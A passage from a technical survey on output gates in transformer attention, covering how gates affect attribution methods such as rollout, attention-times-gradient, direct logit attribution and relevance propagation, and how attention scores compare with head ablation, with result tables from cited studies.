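| Qwen2-VL-7B | at most 0.018 | No clear change in accuracy on questions about relations |
| InternVL3-8B | at most 0.006 | No clear change in two runs, slight harm in a third |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, extra input not rescaled | 0.005 | Text generation collapsed |

The null results may have occurred because the extra input held nothing useful, or because the gate was closed for most of training and the model never learned to use the input. The collapse also provides little evidence about whether the content was useful, because the vectors in that design were 36 times as long as ordinary text embeddings, and Farazi and colleagues prevented the collapse by rescaling them.

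The learned gate of 0.005 in the LLaVA design wasn't really closed either, since accuracy on relational questions was 6.7 points lower with it than with the extra input set to zero. The model normalises each input vector separately, which largely undoes multiplication by a small gate. Normalisation undoes less of the effect of a head's output gate, because the head's contribution is first added to a residual stream that already has a large norm. Attention was also a poor guide to what the extra input contributed, because the models gave the extra positions about 40 times as much attention as chance would predict, whether or not those positions held any content.

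There are gentler versions of the test. One can open one head at a time, and only as far as that head's gate opens elsewhere in ordinary text. Or one can calculate the effect of a very small change. If $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's contribution $c_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial g_i} = \langle \delta_i,\ y_iW_O\rangle$$

A negative value means that opening the gate slightly would improve the prediction. Such a small change keeps the model close to its normal states, but the value may not predict what happens when the gate opens a long way.

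Even a clean result would show only what the trained head writes with its gate open, not what it would have learned if the gate had stayed open throughout training. Qiu and colleagues trained a variant whose gates could not fall below 0.5. Because its gates couldn't close, this model used the first token as a sink, giving it 45.1% of its attention. That is almost as much as in the model without gates and far more than in the model with ordinary ones. A may therefore put a weight of 0.90 on the subject only because its gate can close.

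### Whether attention behind a closed gate has a function

The discussion so far assumes that A's attention to the subject means something. The strongest objection is that training has little reason to shape attention behind a closed gate. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score that goes into the softmax, $u_j = v_jW_O$ the projected value, and $\bar u_i$ the average of the projected values, weighted by attention. Differentiating through the softmax gives

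$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial s_{ij}} = g_i\,\alpha_{ij}\,\langle\delta_i,\ u_j-\bar u_i\rangle$$

The factor in front is the gate-weighted attention, which is the same for A and C, but their training signals differ. If the rest of a head's attention goes to words with an average projected value $w$, then $u_j-\bar u_i$ equals $(1-\alpha_{ij})(u_j-w)$. The overall factor is then $g_i\alpha_{ij}(1-\alpha_{ij})$, which is 0.0045 for A and 0.043 for C. With everything else equal, A's attention at this verb gets about a tenth of the correction that C's gets, so training would do little to change A's pattern even if it were wrong or pointless.

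Kim and colleagues proved that the gate at each query position also multiplies that position's contribution to the gradient of a value vector. In the gated Qwen model, they calculated the gradient for the first token's value with and without the gate, holding the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed. The gate made the gradient much smaller in every layer. Their theorem doesn't cover queries and keys, but the formula above contains the same factor.

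This makes the objection plausible, but there are two reasons not to ignore A's attention. One is that the training signal depends on the gate and the projected value together. If A's projected values are ten times as long as C's, which is possible because the scale of gates is arbitrary, the two heads get about the same signal. The optimiser AdamW, which Qiu and colleagues used, also enlarges updates for parameters whose gradients are consistently small. A gate that is low everywhere therefore needn't slow learning much. The gate's value at this token relative to its values at the head's other tokens matters more.

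The other reason is that a head uses the same matrices at every position. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) describes the gradients in a model whose gate switches attention fully on or off. A position with the gate off sends no gradient to the query matrix, but its key and value still affect later positions with the gate on, so it helps train the key and value matrices. The query matrix is trained only at positions where the gate is on, but it produces queries at every position. A sharp pattern behind a closed gate could therefore be a by-product of one that is useful elsewhere. In that case, A's attention to the subject has no effect at this verb but still indicates what A does at other positions.

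Several experiments could separate a by-product from a meaningless pattern:

- Collect many verbs at which A attends to the subject, and sort them by A's gate. At the verbs where the gate is open, replace A's attention with equal weights on all tokens. If predictions get worse, the pattern has a function there. If the gate never opens while A attends to a subject, the case for a function is weak.
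- Follow A through saved checkpoints. A pattern that formed while the gate was open and remained after it closed may be a leftover from earlier in training.
- Retrain the model, but block gradients to the attention scores wherever the gate is low. If the same pattern forms, then positions with closed gates didn't shape it.

The third experiment takes a lot of compute, but the first takes little enough to run on any released model with gates. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the training dynamics of gated attention as poorly understood and lists how gates evolve during training as a topic for future work.

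### Abstaining and filtering

In Wang's terms, a headwise output gate lets a head abstain when nothing in the context is relevant, but it does not let the head filter out particular values. Head A could be abstaining even though its weight on the subject is 0.90, because softmax weights are relative and the subject may only be the best of several poor matches.

Wang tested whether the two functions leave different traces by adding interference to the values of trained models. In each head and each text, he took the quarter of the values with the shortest vectors and added to each a vector pointing in the direction of another value, almost always one from a different text. The size of the addition, or dose, is relative to the head's median value length. These are the results for models with 124 million parameters:

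| Model | Attention to corrupted values | Attention to learned sink | Rise in loss, dose 0.4 | Rise in loss, dose 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gate nor learned sink | 36% | – | 0.110 | 2.63 |
| Learned sink | 20% | 31% | 0.021 | 0.13 |
| Gate on the value's length | 44% | – | 0.042 | 4.40 |
| Gate on the value's direction | 22% | – | 0.029 | 0.26 |
| Learned sink and direction gate | 19% | 20% | 0.020 | 0.18 |

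The model with a learned sink can't remove interference from a value, so its protection must come from attending less to corrupted values. The model with a length gate attends to them more than the unprotected model does, but its loss rises less than half as much at the lower dose, so its gate must be removing interference. The attention figures show that the two remedies work differently, though they would look similar from loss alone.

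At the higher dose of interference, the length gate backfires because it closes on short values, and a large enough addition makes a corrupted value long enough to pass. The direction gate is vulnerable to interference along the direction that opens it. When Wang added this kind of interference, the loss rose far more than it did with interference along a random direction.

Wang attributes all of the learned sink's protection to reduced attention to the corrupted values, but that attention fell by less than half while the damage fell by four fifths. The gap may partly arise because the unprotected model uses its first token as a sink. That token's value was on average 0.42 times the usual length, so it was probably often among the corrupted values. Corrupting it would disturb the output when the head would otherwise add almost nothing. If so, the experiment partly measures how easily corruption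 disrupts a first-token sink.

The trained gates also confirm that filtering does more than abstaining. The spread of gate values within a row, which would be zero for a gate that only abstained, was 0.05 for the length gate in the smallest models and 0.18 at 124 million parameters. But "noise" may be too strong a word for what these gates remove on ordinary text. They closed most on line breaks, punctuation, articles and conjunctions, and token identity alone explained 81% of the variation in the length gate, so much of the filtering is a fixed weighting of some words over others.

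These experiments used one training run per design and models of at most 350 million parameters. Abstention, at least, is common in a much larger model. Wang found that the learned sink in gpt-oss-20b takes 48% of the attention in layers with a limited window and 34% in the others.

### Five causes of a small contribution

Besides weak attention and a closed gate, a token's contribution can be small because its projected value is short, other tokens cancel it, or there is an attention sink. In models with output gates, sinks are a less likely explanation if each head has its own gate. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that separate gates for each head or channel eliminated sinks, but a single gate shared by all heads at a token did not.

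The causes can combine, for example when a head with a partly closed gate also attends mostly to a sink. The table therefore lists a measurement for each cause, and all of them are worth taking.

| Cause | What is small | Reading that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attention | One token's term | A low standard weight on that token, while the head's output as a whole is of normal length |
| Closed gate | The head's whole output | A long projected output without the gate and a short one with it |
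| Small values | The terms of particular tokens | A high standard weight on a token whose projected value is short compared with others in the same head |
| Cancellation | The head's whole output | Long terms for individual tokens that add up to a short vector before the gate |
| Sink | The head's whole output | Most of the row on a position with a short projected value, or, with a learned sink, weights on real tokens that sum to much less than one |

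## How gates change attributions

Attribution methods divide a model's output, such as the score of its predicted next word, among the input words or the model's components. Most methods for transformers either start from attention maps or pass through the attention layers, so an output gate affects them, but at different points. Some methods omit the gate, as a plain attention map does. Others already include it, so multiplying by the gate again counts it twice.

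### Attention rollout

Rollout combines the attention maps of all $L$ layers into one map that runs from the last layer back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\text{rollout} = \bar A^{(L)}\cdots\bar A^{(1)}, \qquad \bar A^{(l)} = \tfrac12\big(I + A^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $A^{(l)}$ is an average of standard attention maps, so it omits the gate. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) also point out in *LIG* that the method depends only on attention weights and ignores both the size of the values and the feed-forward layers between attention layers.

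Suppose head A from the earlier examples is the only head in its layer. It gives the subject a weight of 0.90 with a gate of 0.05. Ordinary rollout attributes 0.45 of the verb's new vector to the subject, which is half the attention weight. If we instead multiply the attention map by the gate, add the identity and rescale the row to sum to one, the subject's share is 0.045/1.05, or 0.043. The error compounds over layers. A path through two such heads gets 0.20 from ordinary rollout and 0.002 from the gated version.

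We have to add the identity before rescaling. If we rescale the gated map first, a single head's gate cancels out and we get ordinary rollout.

Multiplying by the gate can also overcorrect, because gated models may learn longer value vectors to compensate for small gates. Comparing the length of each head's contribution with the length of the residual stream would avoid this problem. Rollout has another problem in hybrid models such as Qwen3-Next, because it needs an attention map for every layer and three quarters of the attention layers don't have one.

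### Attention times its gradient

Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE), which Chefer and colleagues published in 2021, multiplies each attention weight by its gradient before the rollout. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, write each layer's matrix as

$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A^{(l)})^+ \odot A^{(l)}\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads and the plus sign sets negative gradients to zero. The gradient shows how much the score would change if the weight changed slightly, and in a gated model that already depends on the gate. Let $f$ be the score and $\delta_i$ its gradient with respect to the head's contribution at position $i$. For a headwise gate,

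$$\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\alpha_{ij}} = g_i\,\alpha_{ij}\,\langle\delta_i,\ v_jW_O\rangle$$

The right-hand side is gate-weighted attention multiplied by the effect of the token's projected value on the score. An elementwise gate goes inside the angle brackets, as $(g_i\odot v_j)W_O$. Ordinary backpropagation includes the gate in both cases.

Standard attention maps leave out the gate, so a reader might multiply it into the effective weights. Those weights already include the gate, so this would square it. Head B has a standard weight of 0.30 and a gate of 0.80. If the projected values have equal effects, counting the gate once gives 0.24 for head B and 0.045 for head A. Counting it twice gives 0.192 and 0.00225, which raises the ratio of B to A from about 5 to about 85.

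A small model in Cui and Fan's paper provides a useful check. It has three layers of single-head attention with residual connections and no other operations. When they multiply each layer's map, including the residual connection, by its full gradient and add up the entries, the total is 0.0955 in every layer, which is exactly the model's output. This works because the output is linear in each map. Adding fixed gates to such a model would keep the totals equal to the output, but multiplying by the gates a second time would not. (GAE itself drops negative gradients, so its totals can differ from the output even without gates.)

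Attention times gradient measures how much the attention weights contributed at the gate's current value. It leaves out any influence the input words had by opening or closing the gate.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution asks how much a head adds to the score, or logit, of a particular next word $t$ without passing through later layers. The model divides the final residual stream by a normalisation factor $n$ and takes its dot product with a learned vector $w_t$ for the word. (We can fold the normalisation's fixed multipliers into $w_t$.) Since the stream is a sum, each head has its own share of the logit:

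$$\frac{\langle c_i,\ w_t\rangle}{n} = \frac{g_i}{n}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,\langle v_jW_O,\ w_t\rangle$$

The formula requires the contribution after the gate. A tool that multiplies the ungated output $y_i$ by $W_O$ overstates head A's share by a factor of 20. With an elementwise gate, the tool can even get the sign of a head's contribution wrong. For example, if a head's first output channel raises the logit and its second lowers it with equal strength, an output of (0.9, 1) adds −0.1 to the logit before the gate, but 0.81 − 0.1 = 0.71 after gates of 0.9 and 0.1.

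If $n$ stays fixed, these shares are exact for the direct path and, together with those of the other components, add up to the logit. They don't predict what the logit would be without the head, because removing the head would also change $n$. Suppose the final stream is (3, 4), the normalisation divides by its length, and $w_t$ is (1, 0). The logit is 3/5, or 0.6. A head that contributed (0, 4) has a share of zero, but without it the logit would be 3/3, or 1. The shares also omit the head's effect on later layers, including any effect on their gates.

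### Dividing a product between its factors

None of these calculations divides the credit between the gate and the rest of the head. The rest of the head produces a signal $s$, which is what the head would add to the score with its gate at 1. With the gate at $g$, the head adds $gs$. Methods that trace a score back to the input need a rule for how much of this product to pass back through the gate and how much through the signal.

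For a gate $g$ multiplied by a signal $s$, gradient times input multiplies each factor by the derivative of the product with respect to that factor. Both results equal $gs$, so each factor gets credit for the whole product. This is a reasonable measure of sensitivity, because raising either factor by 1% raises the product by 1%. But the two credits add up to twice what the head contributed. If relevance also doubles at every gate in the backward pass, a path through five gated layers counts 32 times as much as one that bypasses them.

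Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $b$ to the actual input $x$. Let $f_d$ be the derivative of the output with respect to input number $d$. The credit for that input, as Suzuki and colleagues define it, is then

$$\text{credit}_d = (x_d - b_d)\int_0^1 f_d\big(b + u\,(x-b)\big)\,du$$

The credits always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. If the baseline sets both $g$ and $s$ to zero, each gets $gs/2$. Shapley values, which come from game theory, give the same answer. They average a factor's effect over every order of introducing the factors. The first factor introduced adds nothing, and the second adds $gs$.

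This division treats both factors alike, and the arbitrary scale of the gate doesn't affect it. But it doesn't show which factor made the product small. Heads A and C from the previous section have the same two numbers the other way round, and both get 0.0225 for each factor. The gate's share also depends on how one counts the factors. If the attention weight and the projected value count separately, the gate gets a third instead of a half.

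Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a network's output score backwards by fixed rules, normally keeping the total constant from layer to layer. LSTMs are recurrent networks in which sigmoid gates multiply signals to control what enters, stays in and leaves a memory. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) defend a rule called signal-take-all, which gives all of the product's score to the signal and none to the gate. The rule follows the intention of the LSTM's designers, who meant the gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves.

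Their mathematical argument starts from a point where relevance is zero. An LSTM multiplies a gate by a signal, $\sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s)$, and since a sigmoid never reaches zero, the product is zero only when the signal is zero. The nearest such point has the same gate value as the actual input, so only the signal changes between the two, and the first-order terms assign no relevance to the gate. The same argument applies to output gates in attention, which are also sigmoids.

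Signal-take-all is a sensible rule for tracing which tokens supplied the information, but a gate can be the reason for a prediction. For example, if a head writes "good" into the residual stream only when its gate detects no earlier negation, a negation affects the answer through the gate, and the rule gives it no credit along that path.

### Inputs of zero do not close a gate

The equal split assumes a baseline in which the gate is zero. But attributions usually go back to the network's input, and in Qiu and colleagues' formula, which has no bias term, a zero input gives a gate of $\sigma(0)=0.5$. Starting from a gate of 0.5 instead of zero changes the result considerably. The table shows a head with a signal of 1 and a gate of 0.05, which corresponds to a gate input of $z=-2.94$. In the last row, I assume only that the signal grows in proportion along the path from zero.

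| Method | Credit to the gate | Credit to the signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, on the two factors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, both factors from zero | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input, on the gate's input $z$ | −0.14 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients, $z$ and the signal from zero | −0.168 | 0.218 | 0.05 |

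The fourth row follows from the sigmoid's slope, $g(1-g)$, which makes the gate's credit equal to $gs\,z(1-g)$. This credit is negative whenever the gate is below one half, because scaling up a negative $z$ closes the gate further. The last row, which is easier to interpret, starts from a half-open gate. The signal would have contributed much more than 0.05 at that setting, and closing the gate removed most of that contribution.

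Neither baseline is correct in general. A gate of zero never occurs, and a gate of 0.5 is unusually high in a model whose average gate is near 0.1 or 0.2. A more basic problem is that the gate isn't an independent input, since it comes from the same vector as the query at that position. Cui and Fan argue that integrated gradients can't treat attention maps as independent inputs for the same reason, since the model computes the maps from the features it attends to. We can calculate the effect of changing only the gate, but there may be no ordinary input that produces that change.

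### A change between two runs

Comparing two real runs avoids the artificial baseline. Suppose one head runs on two different sentences. In the first run, its gate is 0.8 and its weight on the subject is 0.3, as for head B. In the second, its gate is 0.05 and its weight is 0.9, as for head A. The gate-weighted attention falls from 0.24 to 0.045, a change of −0.195.

| Calculation | Due to the gate | Due to attention | Sum |
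|---|---|---|---|
| Change the gate first | −0.225 | +0.030 | −0.195 |
| Change attention first | −0.675 | +0.480 | −0.195 |
| Shapley (average of both orders) | −0.450 | +0.255 | −0.195 |
| Gradient at the first run | −0.225 | +0.480 | +0.255 |

The Shapley values show that the closing gate more than cancelled the rise in attention. Integrated gradients along a straight line between the runs gives the same two numbers. The gradient at the first run gets even the direction of the change wrong, because it leaves out the interaction between the factors, −0.75 × 0.6 = −0.45. (That its total matches the Shapley credit for attention is a coincidence.)

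Signal-take-all works badly for this comparison because it assigns attention the whole 0.24 in the first run and the whole 0.045 in the second, so the credit for attention falls by 0.195 even though the weight tripled. The Shapley split is clearly better for explaining why a head's contribution changed. Its main weakness is that the two orders can give very different answers, as they do here, and both are worth reporting when that happens.

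### Nearly closed gates have small gradients

A gate's gradient can be tiny even when opening the gate would change the output a great deal. If $z_i$ is the input to a headwise gate, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} = g_i(1-g_i)\,\langle\delta_i,\ y_iW_O\rangle$$

For example, suppose a head would add 4 to the score of the right word if its gate were fully open, and the score rises linearly with the gate. At $z_i=-6$, the gate is 0.0025 and the gradient of the score with respect to $z_i$ is 0.0099. Extending that slope to $z_i=0$ gives a predicted gain of 0.06. The actual gain is 1.99, about 34 times as much, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at −6 and steep near zero.

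The gradients with respect to the head's attention weights and values are also small, as they are in training. This is the right result for measuring what the head contributed, but not what it could contribute. The gradient with respect to the gate's value doesn't have the small factor and equals 4 in this example, but in a real model it too is reliable only for small changes. For larger changes, calculating the output at several gate values is safer.

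### Maps with and without the gate

The clearest tests of whether to include gates come from recurrent models. Mamba, for instance, updates a running state as it reads each token and never computes attention weights, but one can unroll its updates into a matrix of the influence of each earlier token on each output. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write this implicit attention matrix, for each channel, as

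$$H = W'\,\hat\alpha\,Z\,M$$

Here $\hat\alpha$ describes the state updates, $M$ is a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, and $Z$ is an activation function. $W'$ is a diagonal matrix of gates, so it multiplies each row of the matrix by a single gate value. Within any single channel, this is again gate-weighted attention, except that Mamba's gates use a SiLU function, so they can exceed 1 or be slightly negative. An earlier formulation by Ali and colleagues used only $\hat\alpha$. Wolf and colleagues derive similar matrices for Griffin, RWKV, RetNet and HGRN, but not for the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3-Next.

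They tested each part by leaving it out of the matrix, but not out of the model, and using the result to separate objects from backgrounds in photographs. The model was a small vision version of Mamba:

| Parts in the matrix | Pixels correct (%) | Overlap with the true object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.60 | 62.51 |
| All except the gate | 75.11 | 55.78 |
| All except the convolution | 70.01 | 50.64 |
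| State updates only | 72.39 | 53.19 |

The gate improves pixel accuracy by 4.5 points when the other parts are present. But adding the gate and the activation to the state updates without the convolution gives worse results than the state updates alone. The gate is the likely cause, because the activation makes little difference in the full matrix. Adding a correct factor to an incomplete map can therefore make the map worse.

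The model also doesn't necessarily use the objects that people outline in photographs. Covering pixels in order of their supposed relevance comes closer to measuring faithfulness. When Wolf and colleagues covered the most relevant pixels first, the remaining accuracy averaged 12.8% for rollout on the full matrices and 18.8% for rollout on the state updates alone (lower is better). The full matrices add the gate, the convolution and the activation together, so this comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect. In a separate test on film reviews, adding the gate alone consistently improved the attributions.

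### Rules for relevance, tested on LSTMs and Mamba

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared several ways of passing relevance through an LSTM's gates. In one test, they trained 50 tiny LSTMs to read a list of numbers and subtract one from another. The correct attribution is known for this task. The relevance of the subtracted number should have a correlation of −100% with its value, and that of the other number a correlation of 100%. In another test, they removed up to three words per sentence from a sentiment classifier's input, most relevant first, and measured the loss of accuracy. On their scale, 0 means no better than removing words at random, and 100 means as good as ranking the words by the effect of deleting each one.

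| Rule | Subtraction, first number (%) | Subtraction, second number (%) | Removing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 98.5 | −99.3 | 97 |
| Half to each factor | 7.7 | −28.9 | −3 |
| Gradient times input | 97.9 | −98.8 | 66 |

The half rule fails completely, which is surprising because it is the division that Shapley values give. This is probably because a gate multiplies the value stored in the LSTM's memory at each step. Under the half rule, a number therefore loses half its relevance for every step it stays in memory, and after ten steps it has less than a thousandth left. Gradient times input does well on subtraction, perhaps because the trained gates are almost fully open or closed. The sigmoid's slope is near zero there, so the gates get almost no credit, much as under signal-take-all.

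The results also suggest that signal-take-all doesn't always miss negation. In 213 two-word phrases such as "not good" that the classifier rated negative, the negating word's relevance to the negative rating averaged 2.5, and the positive word's averaged −1.4. In an LSTM, though, a word like "not" enters through the signal as well as through the gates.

Mamba gives the opposite result. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, show that an ordinary gradient doubles the relevance at the gate on each layer's output, and they correct this by passing half to each factor. They scored each rule by deleting words or parts of images, either most relevant first or least relevant first, and measuring the gap between the two curves. A larger gap is better:

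| Rule at the output gate | SST-2 (film reviews) | ImageNet (photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Half to each factor | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Ordinary gradient | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| All to the signal | 1.577 | 3.592 |

Signal-take-all is worse here than leaving the doubling uncorrected. But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use a rule much like it inside the same model's state updates, where they hold the input-dependent parameters constant, so these receive no relevance. Removing that rule lowers the scores to 0.577 and 0.144, a much larger loss than any in the table.

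The two sets of results are compatible. In a memory that multiplies the same value repeatedly, giving half the relevance to the gate at each step leaves little for earlier inputs. An output gate acts only once per layer, so the half rule doesn't cause this problem there, and it lets relevance reach the words that set the gate.

Softmax attention with an output gate resembles Mamba in having one gate per layer and an LSTM in using a sigmoid. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) gives some reason to treat Mamba as the better guide. It shows that gated recurrent networks can compute linear attention exactly, and that linear recurrent networks with multiplicative interactions learn to do so in practice, whereas LSTMs do not. Linear attention has no softmax, however, so the half rule is a reasonable starting point for gated softmax models but is not established for them.

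Software for ordinary transformers may not apply either rule. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends relevance propagation to attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient version as the input times a modified gradient, with special rules at nonlinearities, attention and normalisation layers. Suzuki and colleagues object that AttnLRP needs its rules redesigned for each operation, and an output gate adds another. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) says that activation functions usually pass relevance through unchanged. If a program applies that rule to the sigmoid but uses the ordinary gradient for the multiplication, the gate and the signal each get the whole product, the same doubling that occurs in Mamba.

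The choice of gate rule matters less for ranking heads. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) uses relevance propagation to score heads in translation models, and stops at the layer of interest instead of continuing to the input. At that layer, the half rule gives each head's signal half of the product's relevance and signal-take-all gives it all of it, so both rules rank the heads in the same order. The rules at gates in later layers can still change the order, because they affect how much relevance reaches each head.

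## Which measures agree with removing a head

Standard weights, gate-weighted attention and contribution weights all describe a model that is running normally. To find out whether a head matters, researchers change its contribution, let the rest of the model run, and see what happens to the output. The size of that change is the head's causal importance. It depends on what they put in place of the contribution, and there are three common choices:

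- Zero ablation replaces the contribution $c_i$ with a zero vector.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average over many texts. As Kadem and Zheng explain, this lowers the risk of producing activations that never occur in normal use.
- Activation patching replaces it with what the same head contributes on another prompt, ideally one that differs in a single respect.

Suppose a head adds 5 to the score of the right answer on one prompt, 4 on an average prompt, and 1 on a version of the prompt with the key fact scrambled. If effects are additive, zero ablation gives the head an importance of 5, which is everything it adds. Mean ablation gives 1, which is only what it adds beyond its average, and patching gives 4, which is only what depends on the key fact.

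The methods differ most for a head that writes the same vector on every input, as some broadcast sinks in vision models nearly do. Zero ablation may show that the model can't work without this head. Mean ablation and patching replace the head's output with that same vector, so they give the head an importance of zero.

### Removing a head that has a gate

Zeroing a head has the same effect as setting its output gate to zero, and in a gated model the gate is already close to zero at many tokens. If a gate is at 0.018, zeroing the head removes only the 1.8% of its output that passes through the gate. Zero ablation therefore measures what the head contributes at its current gate value and does not measure what it would contribute with the gate open.

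Later layers in a gated model receive near-zero contributions from many heads during training, so setting a head's output to zero is probably less artificial in a gated model than in one without gates. It is still artificial at tokens where the gate would normally be open.

Mean ablation is harder to apply, because the result depends on whether the average replaces the head's output before or after the gate. Suppose a head's output before the gate is always the same vector of length 10. Its gate is 0.9 at one token in ten and 0.01 at the others, so the head writes a vector of length 9 at the first group and 0.1 at the rest. The average contribution has length 0.99. Inserting that average after the gate removes most of what the head writes at the important tokens and increases what it writes at the others. Inserting the average before the gate changes nothing, because the output there never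 varies, so the head looks useless even though its gate carries information. Studies of gated models should report where they inserted the average.

### Finding heads that do nothing

The largest comparison of scores with ablation looks for heads that a model can do without. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. None of them has output gates. They started with six scores:

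| Score | Marks a head as inactive when |
|---|---|
| First-token attention | the average weight on the first token is high |
| Attention entropy | attention concentrates on a few tokens |
| First value length | the first token's value vector is short |
| Average value length | the value vectors are short |
| Last output length | the head's output at the last token is short |
| Average output length | the head's output is short on average |

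Each score also has a version divided by the average for the heads in the same layer, which brings the total to 12 scores. The division matters because vector lengths vary a lot with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1 could be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last.

The test was to zero every head that a score marked as inactive and measure accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, with five worked examples in each prompt. The selection was made afresh for every prompt, so a head could be inactive on one question and active on the next. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues then raised the share of zeroed heads in steps, up to about 30%. The table gives the largest percentage of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's:

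| Model | First-token attention | Best of the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6 | 17.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6 | 12.2 |

On average, more than 12% of heads were removable, and first-token attention missed more than 7% of all heads. The right-hand column slightly overstates the results, because it uses whichever of eleven scores did best for each model on the same questions. But one score, average output length relative to the layer, ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. First-token attention ranked first in two.

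The percentages also depend on the task. By the same standard, the models could lose 21% of their heads on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and 14% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to.

First-token attention fails partly because some models also use other tokens as sinks. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use its second token, and OLMo-2 models use additional ones. To mark 15% of heads as inactive in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.077, so a head could count as inactive while giving the first token only about 8% of its attention. A score that added up attention to every sink would be a fairer test of attention weights. The result is still evidence against using the first token alone, as the implicit gate does in its simplest form.

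The scores also pick out different heads. When each score marked about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 19% of the heads marked by any other score, except the layer-relative version of the first-token score, were also marked by the first-token score. Choosing at random would give about 10%.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured output lengths before the output projection $W_O$. In three models they also measured them after the projection, and could then remove 8.3% of heads on average instead of 8.6%. The projection made little difference to this test, although it can matter a great deal for an individual head.

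### Why short outputs are a better guide than long ones

It isn't surprising that output length agrees with zero ablation, because the length of a head's contribution is the size of the change that zeroing makes. A rough calculation shows what this does and doesn't guarantee. If $f$ is the score of the right answer and $\delta_i$ is its gradient with respect to the head's contribution at position $i$, then for small changes

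$$f(c)-f(0)\approx\sum_i\langle\delta_i,\ c_i\rangle$$

A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. A head with very short contributions therefore has little effect unless the score is unusually sensitive to them. A head with long contributions may have a large effect, or none if they point in directions that don't matter for this answer. So length should be better at identifying heads that can be removed with little effect than at identifying heads that are important for a task.

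For mean ablation, the same calculation uses $c_i-\bar c$ in place of $c_i$, where $\bar c$ is the head's average contribution. A head that always writes the same long vector would score high on length, but mean-ablating it would change nothing. Distance from the average is therefore a better score than length for tests that use mean ablation.

### Finding heads that retrieve an answer

To find the heads that a task needs, a measure has to take into account the direction of each head's output. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) look for heads that use a hidden sentence (the needle) when the answer isn't a copy of the words they attend to. In their example, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" in the needle and pushes the model towards the answer "Yuki". Wu and colleagues' argmax retrieval score gives such a head no credit, because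 the attended word and the generated word don't match.

Their score, LOCOS, is a form of direct logit attribution that keeps the source tokens separate. If $w_t$ is the model's output vector for the answer token $t$, then source token $j$ contributes

$$\phi_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,\langle v_jW_O,\ w_t\rangle$$

They add this up over the needle $N$ and subtract what a stretch of the same length contributes elsewhere, on average. With $n_i$ tokens available at position $i$, this gives

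$$\Phi_i=\sum_{j\in N}\phi_{ij}-\frac{|N|}{n_i-|N|}\sum_{j\notin N}\phi_{ij}$$

A head's score is the average of $\Phi_i$ over the steps at which the model outputs a correct answer token. In one illustration, a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens contributes 4.7. The remaining 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens. Subtracting this average from the needle's contribution gives about 4.5. Without the subtraction, a head that favours the answer from everywhere in the text would look like a retrieval head.

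Gema and colleagues also prove that scores built from attention alone are the same for any two heads with the same attention map, even if one head writes towards the answer and the other writes something unrelated. This is because any weighted sum of attention weights depends on the head only through its attention map, as long as the choice of coefficients doesn't involve the values or $W_O$.

This argument extends to gates, which Gema and colleagues don't consider. Gate-weighted attention can distinguish two heads with the same attention map and different gates, but not two heads that differ only in their values or output projections. In a gated model, $\phi_{ij}$ has to include the gate, as does any direct logit attribution.

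A second proof shows that if a head's projected values all push towards the answer by the same amount, LOCOS equals that amount times a difference in attention. Attention should be enough in this case, but the amount can vary from head to head, so the two scores can still rank heads differently.

The proofs show that attention scores can fail, but not how often. To find out, Gema and colleagues disabled the top-ranked heads in six models without output gates, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, and tested the models on 800 new questions from NoLiMa, a benchmark whose answers don't share wording with the needle. The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

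| How they chose the heads | 5 heads disabled | 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
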